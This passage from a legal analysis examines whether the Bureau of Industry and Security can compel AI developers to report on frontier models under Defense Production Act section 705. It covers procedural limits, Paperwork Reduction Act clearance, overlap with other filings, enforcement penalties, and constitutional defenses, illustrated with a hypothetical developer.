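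The 2024 AI proposal was much vaguer because, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out, BIS did not limit its questions to the listed topics. An inquiry that covers whatever BIS decides to ask has no defined scope. Nothing in the proposal prevented BIS from solving this by writing a short statement of scope for each set of questions.

Part 702 also defines a survey as a request that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". BIS promised no such study of AI, though it needed one if its follow-up questions were a survey. If they were not a survey, part 702's rule on scope and purpose did not literally apply, and BIS would have been using section 705 without the safeguards that Congress told the President to put in regulations. BIS could have fixed this by adding one sentence to the proposal that applied the existing rule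 to the AI questions.

A procedural mistake would not necessarily invalidate the agency's demand. Courts generally make agencies follow their own regulations, a principle associated with *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). But in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let an agency relax a procedural rule that existed mainly for the agency's own benefit, unless the person complaining could show substantial harm. A company would probably lose if it received a clear letter and later found that an internal memo was missing, but it would have a better case if it couldn't tell what the inquiry covered.

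Part 702 also lets a recipient request an exemption, for example because it has no connection with the subject or has been in business for less than a year. The second ground was presumably meant for small new firms, but it might also cover a well-funded AI developer that plans a very large training run within months of its founding. BIS can refuse the request, and the original deadline keeps running while it decides.

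### Notice and comment under section 709

BIS can send a survey without asking for public comment because a survey is not a regulation. A standing duty to report requires a regulation, and section 709 of the DPA sets the procedure for issuing one.

Section 709 of the DPA requires an agency to publish a regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and respond to the comments in writing when it issues the final rule. These requirements apply even though the same section exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that governs how agencies make rules. The exemption therefore does not let BIS impose AI reporting without public notice and comment.

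Section 709 is in some ways stricter than the APA. The APA sets no minimum comment period, exempts rules that involve a military function, and lets an agency skip comments for "good cause". Section 709 has no military exception. An official can waive its requirements in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but only for a temporary regulation, and must publish the reasons and still take comments for 30 days before making the rule final. FEMA used a temporary rule in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks and gloves. An attack carried out with a new AI model might justify a temporary rule requiring AI reports, but simply wanting the data sooner would not.

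The government might argue that the APA's good-cause exception applies because section 709 requires comment "consistent with" section 553(b) of title 5, which contains that exception. This argument is weak because Congress wrote a narrower waiver into section 709 itself, and an agency would hardly ever need that waiver if the broader exception were also available.

The exemption also doesn't cover sections 701 through 706 of title 5, which provide for judicial review, so a company could still ask a court to strike down an AI reporting rule as arbitrary or beyond BIS's power. The original 1950 text excluded functions under the DPA from nearly all of the APA. Congress replaced it with the present wording in 1992, which makes it hard to argue that the broader exemption survives.

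BIS did not cite section 709 in its 2024 proposal but seems to have complied with it. It published the proposal on September 11 and took comments for exactly 30 days, until October 11. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* counts 50 comments, each of which BIS would have had to consider before issuing a final rule.

Several comments asked for more reporting. Chaudhry, for the Future of Life Institute, wanted a confidential reporting channel for workers at AI companies, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a voluntary one for company staff and third parties. SIIA complained that BIS had underestimated the work involved, which was partly a procedural objection because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to estimate the burden of its questions.

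A more serious procedural objection was that BIS asked for comments on a list of topics and planned to write the actual questions for companies later, so the public had no chance to comment on most of them. A court might accept this, because agencies often settle the details of a form after issuing the rule. It would be less likely to do so for BIS's open-ended last category, where the notice gave almost no idea of what BIS would ask.

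A future administration would have to start again, because Biden's order is gone and the comments are more than two years old.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. An approved form displays a control number. If a form has no valid number, or doesn't tell recipients that they may ignore a form without one, the government can't penalize anybody for failing to answer it. A company can raise this as a complete defense at any stage, including in court. The Act defines "penalty" to include court orders as well as fines, so the defense could also block an order to hand over the answers. BIS repeated the basic rule in its Federal Register proposal for the AI reports.

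The government has two possible arguments against the defense, but neither looks promising for an AI survey. The Act exempts investigations of specific companies but expressly covers general investigations of an entire industry. In *United States v. Hicks* (1991), the Ninth Circuit denied the defense to a man who had not filed tax returns, because Congress itself had imposed the duty to file. Section 705, by contrast, imposes no duty until an official makes a demand.

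The ten-recipient threshold matters more for AI than for most industries because BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies would qualify. Under OMB's regulations, a reporting requirement in a rule of general application counts as reaching ten or more recipients, whatever the real number. For a one-time survey, OMB counts the recipients over 12 months, so a survey of eight developers might need no clearance. But OMB presumes that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten, and eight companies could easily be most of the developers training the largest models. BIS would therefore be unwise to rely on having fewer than ten recipients.

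The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to collect the AI reports under control number 0694-0119, a "generic" clearance that covers its industrial-base surveys as a group, so that BIS doesn't have to seek full approval for each one. When BIS asked the Office of Management and Budget to extend this clearance in August 2025, it estimated the total burden at 308,000 hours a year. The 5,000 hours that BIS expected for the AI reports would be about 1.6 percent of that. In 2024, BIS had concluded that an increase of this size didn't require a change to its overall estimate.

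The arithmetic is fine, but the reports fit the clearance poorly in other ways. OMB's 2010 guidance recommends generic clearances mainly for voluntary, uncontroversial requests that take little time. BIS's surveys are already mandatory, so OMB has evidently been flexible with BIS. But BIS described these surveys in the 2024 notice as work for other agencies, with "a few non-standard questions" in some of them. A presidential order called for the AI reports, which would have consisted largely of answers to non-standard questions.

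A separate clearance would have been safer, though a company might not succeed in challenging the shortcut in court. The Act bars judges from reviewing OMB's decision to approve a collection of information contained in a rule. If OMB had accepted BIS's plan and the forms had displayed a current number, the defense would probably have failed. The time to object is when OMB asks for comments. After that, a recipient can do little more than check that the number on the form is real and hasn't expired, since an approval lasts at most three years.

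### Was the January 2024 survey properly authorized?

The 2012 delegation and part 702 already gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the basic authority to send its first AI survey, so it needed no new regulation. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot.

BIS does not appear to have named the recipients, and neither does Boak's report from that week. On the day the survey went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke publicly about using the DPA to make technology companies disclose such models, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). MuckRock's *AI disclosures*, a public-records request for the answers, lists Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Those names are plausible, but the requester supplied them,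 so they don't show who received the survey.

BIS also hasn't said publicly whether the survey had paperwork clearance. An ordinary new clearance takes at least 90 days, because it requires 60 days of public comment and then another 30 before OMB can decide. BIS sent the survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, so it must have used an existing clearance, obtained an emergency one, or believed it didn't need one because it was writing to fewer than ten companies.

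An existing clearance is the most likely explanation. BIS's 2025 filing for its generic clearance mentions a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment," which is probably the January 2024 survey. This doesn't prove that the form displayed a valid number, but a recipient could check the cover page.

The data condition was probably easy to meet in January 2024, when no American agency was routinely collecting details of unreleased models. It was already getting harder to meet when BIS published its proposed rule, because thirteen days earlier the US AI Safety Institute, also part of Commerce, had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. BIS's proposal did not discuss whether those tests would give the government some of the same information. BIS arguably didn't have to address this yet, because the condition applies when officials use the power,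 which would have been when BIS sent out its questions.

### Could reports filed elsewhere defeat a new demand?

Developers now give governments far more information than they did in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden chose. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations and to report serious incidents.

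These filings probably couldn't defeat a whole new demand from BIS, but they could knock out individual questions.

| Item | Where similar information may already be | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power of clusters | No regular filing under these AI laws | Little |
| Planned training runs | EU notices about large models | Some, but BIS may not be able to get them |
| Security of training and weights | Frameworks published under California law | General practices, not specific defenses |
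| Red-team results on cyber abilities | Voluntary federal testing | Possibly most of it |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | California and EU filings on severe risks | Summaries rather than full results |

The overlap is largest for red-team results, where BIS's legal case is already weakest, and smallest for computing clusters, where it is strongest.

Whether state and European filings count depends on the phrase "any Federal or other responsible agency". The word "other" must cover some agencies that aren't federal, and state agencies are the obvious candidates. California's emergency office is legally responsible for the reports it receives, so it fits the phrase well. The European Commission is a less certain case. The text doesn't exclude foreign regulators, but Congress was probably not thinking of them in 1950. EU confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission can share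 with other governments, and data that BIS can't obtain aren't "available" in practice.

BIS changed this wording when it wrote part 702, which says a survey may not duplicate adequate data "already available to BIS from a Federal or other authoritative source". "Source" is wider than "agency" and could include a safety framework on a developer's own website. But "available to BIS" is narrower than the statute's wording, because it seems to excuse BIS from looking for data that another agency has and hasn't shared. A company could rely on the statute to argue that BIS must still look for that data, since a regulation can't remove a condition that Congress imposed. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a similar test, under which the agency must certify that its questions don't unnecessarily duplicate information it could reasonably get elsewhere.

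Voluntary federal testing gives companies their best argument, because a federal agency plainly has the data from those tests. In Executive Order 14409, the White House directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are advanced enough to fall under the voluntary framework. If the NSA has already measured how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, BIS would have to explain why it also needs the developer's own results.

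BIS can reasonably answer that the NSA may not be free to pass on its results, because the order makes a developer's cooperation subject to limits on how the government may use and disclose what it learns. A company can't fairly insist that the NSA withhold the results from BIS while also arguing that BIS can get them from the NSA. The company could solve the problem by agreeing to let the agencies share them.

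Secrecy makes the overlap hard to judge from outside. Protect Democracy Project's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), sent in August, sought the framework's text, participants and legal basis. The nonprofit later sued, and the administration agreed in September to a process for the request but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that took part knows what it handed over, but BIS may not know what the NSA has.

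Commerce has its own AI center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If CAISSI held a developer's test results, BIS could hardly call them unavailable, since both are part of Commerce. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about who controls the center's information.

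Suppose that Fernhollow, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, let the NSA test its new model in August and sent California a two-page summary of its internal risks in September. In October, BIS asks for its cyber test results, its biological weapons results and the location of its cluster. Fernhollow can refer BIS to the NSA for the cyber results and offer to let BIS see them. It can cite the California summary for the biological weapons results, but that summary is not "adequate" if BIS has a valid need for the underlying scores. It can't object that another agency already has adequate data on the cluster's location, so it should answer that request.

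A court would probably give BIS some leeway on what counts as adequate data, because the statute requires only that officials be "assured" that no such data exist. But officials can't be assured of something they never checked. BIS could protect itself fairly easily by asking the NSA, CAISI and California what data they hold and keeping a record of the replies. If it sent its questions to companies without first checking with anyone, a company would have a decent procedural objection even if the existing data later turned out to be incomplete.

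## What happens if a company refuses

BIS can't fine a company for ignoring its questions about AI. Section 705 doesn't authorize civil fines, and section 706 gives the Attorney General control of all litigation under the Act, so BIS would have to ask the Justice Department to take the company to court. The department could seek a court order requiring the company to answer, or it could prosecute. The company might also be able to sue first.

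### Court orders and contempt

Section 705(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, lets the government enforce a subpoena in any federal district where the company "is found or resides or transacts business". A large AI developer does business almost everywhere, so the government can choose among many courts. The judge can order the company to send a witness, produce documents, or both, and can punish disobedience as contempt.

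Contempt is probably the most expensive risk, because section 705 sets no limit on the fines. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld a $350,000 contempt fine against Twitter, which had finished handing over records under a search warrant about three days after a deadline that the trial judge had ordered. The judge had set the fine at $50,000 for the first day and doubled it each day after that. At that rate, ten days of refusal would cost:

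$50,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ $51 million

Another judge might choose a much gentler schedule, but even a rich company can't safely treat contempt as a business expense.

A company that receives a subpoena has some protections. Its witnesses may bring a lawyer and make a record of their testimony. The original documents can stay in its offices if it supplies certified copies or agrees with the government on a written statement of what they contain. The written statement would help a developer that doesn't want to hand over detailed security plans.

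The subpoena procedure is poorly suited to quarterly AI reports. It lets a judge order testimony and documents, but a company can't produce a notice it never wrote. To get that notice, the government would turn to section 706(a), which allows a court to order compliance with any provision of the Act. The government can apply for an order as soon as it judges that a company "is about to" break the law, so it wouldn't have to wait for a missed deadline.

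Under Section 706(a), a court "shall" grant an order once the government shows a violation, but a judge can probably still refuse. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical words in a wartime price-control law and held that judges kept their usual discretion to refuse an injunction. Congress used nearly the same wording in the DPA six years later. A judge could therefore enforce some of BIS's questions and not others, or decline to issue an order against a company that had already answered most of them.

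### Fines and prison

Section 705(c) makes it a crime to willfully fail to do anything required by the section or by a rule or order under it. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992.

The maximum fine is higher than the $10,000 stated in Section 705, because a general statute on federal fines raises it. An offense with a one-year maximum sentence is a Class A misdemeanor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*. For that class, 18 U.S.C. 3571 allows fines of up to $200,000 for an organization (US Code (2011)) and $100,000 for an individual (US Code's *Sentence of fine*). These higher limits apply unless the law creating the offense provides an exemption, according to Department of Justice guidance on tax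 prosecutions (2024), and Section 705 provides none.

H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the DPA, would raise the fine in section 705(c) to $100,000. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an increase in the maximum from $10,000, which is accurate for section 705 read alone. Once the general statute is included, the bill changes nothing:

| Maximum fine per offense | Section 705(c) alone | With the general fines statute | If H.R. 7688 passed |
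|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Company | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The general statute also allows a fine of twice the money gained or lost through the offense. Prosecutors would struggle to use this against an AI developer that refused to report, since they would have to show that it profited from the refusal and not just from selling the model.

Fernhollow, the hypothetical developer, plans a training run that would cost about $282 million. If it skipped four quarterly notices and prosecutors charged each one separately, the ordinary maximum fine would total $800,000, or less than 0.3 percent of the run's cost. The threat of prison is more serious. A company can't go to prison, but section 705(c) applies to "any person", which could include an executive who decided to refuse.

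Prosecutors would also have to prove that the refusal was willful. The Supreme Court explained in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that this usually means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A company that promptly tells BIS in writing why it thinks a question falls outside section 705 would therefore be hard to convict, though a conviction is possible. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Court held that misunderstanding a legal duty was a defense, but knowing about the duty and believing it to be unconstitutional was not.

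A company that gives a false answer risks a heavier penalty than one that refuses openly. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

A company seems unlikely to be prosecuted just for not answering an ordinary survey. BIS's estimates imply that about 7,000 companies a year don't reply to its surveys, and the Justice Department isn't prosecuting thousands of them. This is less reassuring for an AI developer, because BIS would immediately notice a missing answer if it had written to only a dozen companies.

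### Suing before the government does

A developer that BIS required to report could sue without waiting to be prosecuted, and a trade group could sue on behalf of a member in that position. Most critics of the 2023 order, such as think tanks and state attorneys general, wouldn't have to file reports, so they would have trouble showing the concrete injury that federal courts require.

A company can generally sue under the APA only over final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A final BIS rule would easily meet this test, but a proposed rule would not. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before anyone enforced it, because they otherwise had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of serious penalties. AI developers would face much the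 same choice under a quarterly reporting rule.

It is less clear whether a company could challenge a one-time survey before the government tries to enforce it. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to hear an early challenge to a tax summons because the tax authorities needed a judge to enforce it, and the objectors could make their arguments then. The government would say the same about a section 705 subpoena. The company could cite *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), which let landowners challenge an environmental order immediately because penalties were building up while they waited. A BIS letter warning of prison is somewhat similar to that order. A court would probably still tell the company to wait, unless the government had gone beyond the standard warning on a form and moved closer to prosecution.

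Suing over a presidential order is harder than suing over an agency's action. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports, so companies had no duty to report until Commerce acted. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the President, and under *Dalton v. Specter*, a company can't turn an ordinary claim that he misread a statute into a constitutional one.

Anthropic met this problem in its case against the Trump administration. In February 2026 Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's products after its contract dispute with the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, treated Anthropic's claims quite differently from one another:

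- **The claim that Trump lacked the power to issue the directive** failed, partly because of *Dalton*.
- **The APA claims** succeeded against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. They failed against Commerce and some others, because the record didn't show that those agencies had reached a final decision.
- **The First Amendment and due process claims** succeeded even against Commerce.

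Lin also noted that the President was not a party and that the relief would apply to the agencies carrying out his directive. A company challenging an AI reporting requirement would likewise sue Commerce rather than the President.

*Dalton* does not block every challenge, though. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the D.C. Circuit reviewed Clinton's order on striking workers in a suit against the official who enforced it. The court read *Dalton* as covering only decisions that a statute leaves to the President's discretion, so a judge can still decide whether his action conflicts with the statute. A company could therefore get a ruling on the limits of section 705 even if a judge wouldn't second-guess the President's view of which information is useful.

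H.R. 7688, a U.S. House bill, would allow civil actions challenging anything done under the DPA to be brought only in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court. That would produce a binding ruling sooner, but the company would lose the chance to develop evidence before a trial judge. The bill doesn't appear to stop a company from raising the same objections in a district court if the government sues.

### Why nobody seems to have challenged the 2024 reports

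No company appears to have sued over the January 2024 survey that Boak covered, or to have fought it in an enforcement case. BIS hasn't published the answers, so a company may have declined to answer some questions without BIS taking action.

The companies had little to gain from a lawsuit. Several leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and share information about risks, so suing to keep test results from the government would have looked bad. Answering was confidential and fairly easy, whereas a lawsuit would have been public. The proposed quarterly rule would have been a larger burden, but it was never finalized, and the revocation of Biden's order removed any urgency. None of this suggests that the companies' lawyers thought section 705 covered every question.

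Since then, companies have had another reason to avoid a legal fight with the government. In a dispute that did not involve a section 705 demand, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms and lost access to federal customers because of the government's response. Lin found that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and the government was likely to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon designation of the company under another statute, finding "ample support" for it over one judge's dissent (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply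 Risk Ban*). A developer that sells to the government might reasonably answer BIS's questions even if it expected to win in court.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches can apply to demands for company records, but the government doesn't need a warrant or evidence of wrongdoing to make them. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld subpoenas to newspapers in an investigation of wages and hours. Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, it upheld an order that made salt producers file new reports with the Federal Trade Commission. *Morton Salt* is the closer precedent for AI because AI companies would also have to write reports, not just hand over existing files.

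Together, the cases require that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the information be reasonably relevant to that inquiry, and that the demand not be too vague or burdensome.

Objections that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome rarely succeed. Congress called for continuous assessment of industry in the DPA's policy statement, so questions about computing capacity are plainly relevant. About 333 hours of work a year would hardly disrupt a business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Repeated reporting isn't unusual either. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions as they occurred. A company could have a stronger objection to BIS's open-ended final category, because a judge can't easily decide whether information is relevant to an inquiry with no clear subject.

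Authority is the most promising ground for refusing, because it lets a company raise the statutory arguments, including the major questions doctrine. A court could reject a demand for biological weapons results on this ground if it decided that they don't help administer the DPA. A developer's claim that it isn't part of the industrial base is weaker. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Court held that a trial judge should have enforced a subpoena without first deciding whether the law at issue covered the company's factories. A developer may similarly have to answer before a court decides whether it is part of the industrial base, because the inquiry is meant to find out what it can supply.

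The government did take section 705 demands to court in the early 1950s, when the DPA still authorized price controls:

- The Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953) arose from federal agents' examination of a Seattle car dealer's records in March 1952.
- A case summary on Leagle, a legal database, describes an appeal by a Seattle car dealer against a court order enforcing an inspection under section 705(a).
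- In another case on Leagle, the government asked a court in May 1952 to make a company produce about 17 months of sales invoices.

These cases show that section 705 worked as an enforcement tool, but they are limited precedents for AI. The price rules required businesses to keep the invoices, and officials needed them to check whether a seller had broken the rules. The invoices therefore had an obvious link to administering the Act, which a model's score on a biology test does not have.

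The Fourth Amendment gives more protection against physical inspection. Section 705 mentions inspecting "premises", but *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) generally requires a warrant when a business refuses to let inspectors in, and no exception obviously applies to an AI data center. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest records, because the law gave them no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An executive prosecuted for refusing a BIS survey could make the same objection if no judge had reviewed the demand beforehand. The government therefore has another reason to seek a court order before it prosecutes.

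A company can't refuse on the ground that its answers might incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment privilege belongs only to individuals. An employee called to testify could still claim it.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a company could argue that a compulsory report on its AI models is forced speech.

The government's best answer is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission requires large investment managers to report their holdings every quarter, and one manager objected to disclosing its holdings even to the agency. The D.C. Circuit rejected the objection, stressing that the agency was the only audience at that stage. The quarterly reports to BIS would have been similar, since BIS promised to keep them confidential.

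Two court rulings would be a serious obstacle if BIS instead required developers to post a public warning about their models' dangers. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that companies state publicly when their products had not been found free of minerals that financed war in central Africa. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that required social media companies to submit reports, which the state would publish, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

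A requirement to write confidential reports can still raise First Amendment problems, however. Another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that made online businesses write assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court said this was no reason to exempt the requirement from the First Amendment and held that it was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had also struck down California's demand for charities' confidential donor lists in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), although that case was about freedom of association.

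Most of BIS's questions look more like the investment reports than like California's assessments of harmful content, because they cover facts such as the location of a cluster, the start date of a training run and the score on a completed test. BIS also didn't ask companies to restrict anything users could read, which was a large part of the problem with the California law. But if BIS relied on its broad definition of red-team testing to ask which of a chatbot's answers were harmful, the developer would have a respectable First Amendment argument against that question, though probably not against the rest of the survey.

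### Trade secrets and section 705(d)

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides. The Court held that if the law promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, using or disclosing it contrary to that promise could be a taking.

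Under Section 705(d), officials may not publish or disclose information a company provides if the company requests confidential treatment or the President deems the information confidential, unless the President determines that keeping it secret would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

The confidentiality rule weakens a takings claim against the demand itself, because a secret shared only with BIS keeps nearly all its commercial value. If officials later published the answers, the company would have a stronger claim because it could point to a statutory promise, though the exception for national defense makes that claim less certain. The government would argue that companies knew disclosure was possible. But Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while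 an AI developer would get nothing in return for a compulsory report. If the President published a developer's training methods, the developer would have a good claim for compensation.

It is less clear whether section 705(d) stops BIS from passing answers to other agencies. Until 1992 it contained another paragraph that barred disclosing information collected by the old Office of Price Stabilization to "another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. The surviving rule has no such words, so the government can argue that Congress knew how to ban sharing between agencies and didn't do so in general. BIS also often conducts surveys for other agencies, so a company should ask who will see the data before it answers.

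Even a valid takings claim can't block the demand, because the normal remedy, as the Court explained in *Monsanto*, is a suit for compensation afterward, not an injunction. Section 705(d) also offers little protection if hackers steal the company's answers, since it punishes only willful violations. A company worried about theft would do better to negotiate how it delivers the information.

### Refusing part of a demand

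A defect in the paperwork, such as a missing control number, could justify ignoring BIS altogether, because it could block any penalty until BIS fixed the form. The other defenses mostly apply to particular questions, so a sensible company would refuse those and answer the rest.

Suppose BIS sends Fernhollow, which still has no defense contract, a subpoena for the location of its cluster, its plans for protecting the training run from sabotage, and the results of biological weapons tests it has already conducted. Fernhollow should give the location, because it has no good argument for withholding it. It could offer a written statement about its security instead of the plans, mark everything confidential, and send BIS a letter explaining that the biological results fall outside section 705. The letter would make a prosecution for willful refusal much harder.

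If the Justice Department went to court, the judge would probably order Fernhollow to answer the security questions but might use the Fourth Amendment's relevance and burden tests to limit the detail. Fernhollow would have its best chance of defeating a question outright with a statutory argument against reporting the biological results. The First Amendment would add little, because the results are scores, which are facts, and only BIS would see them. If the judge ruled against it, Fernhollow could appeal and ask for a stay pending appeal. Without a stay, it would have to hand over the results or risk contempt.
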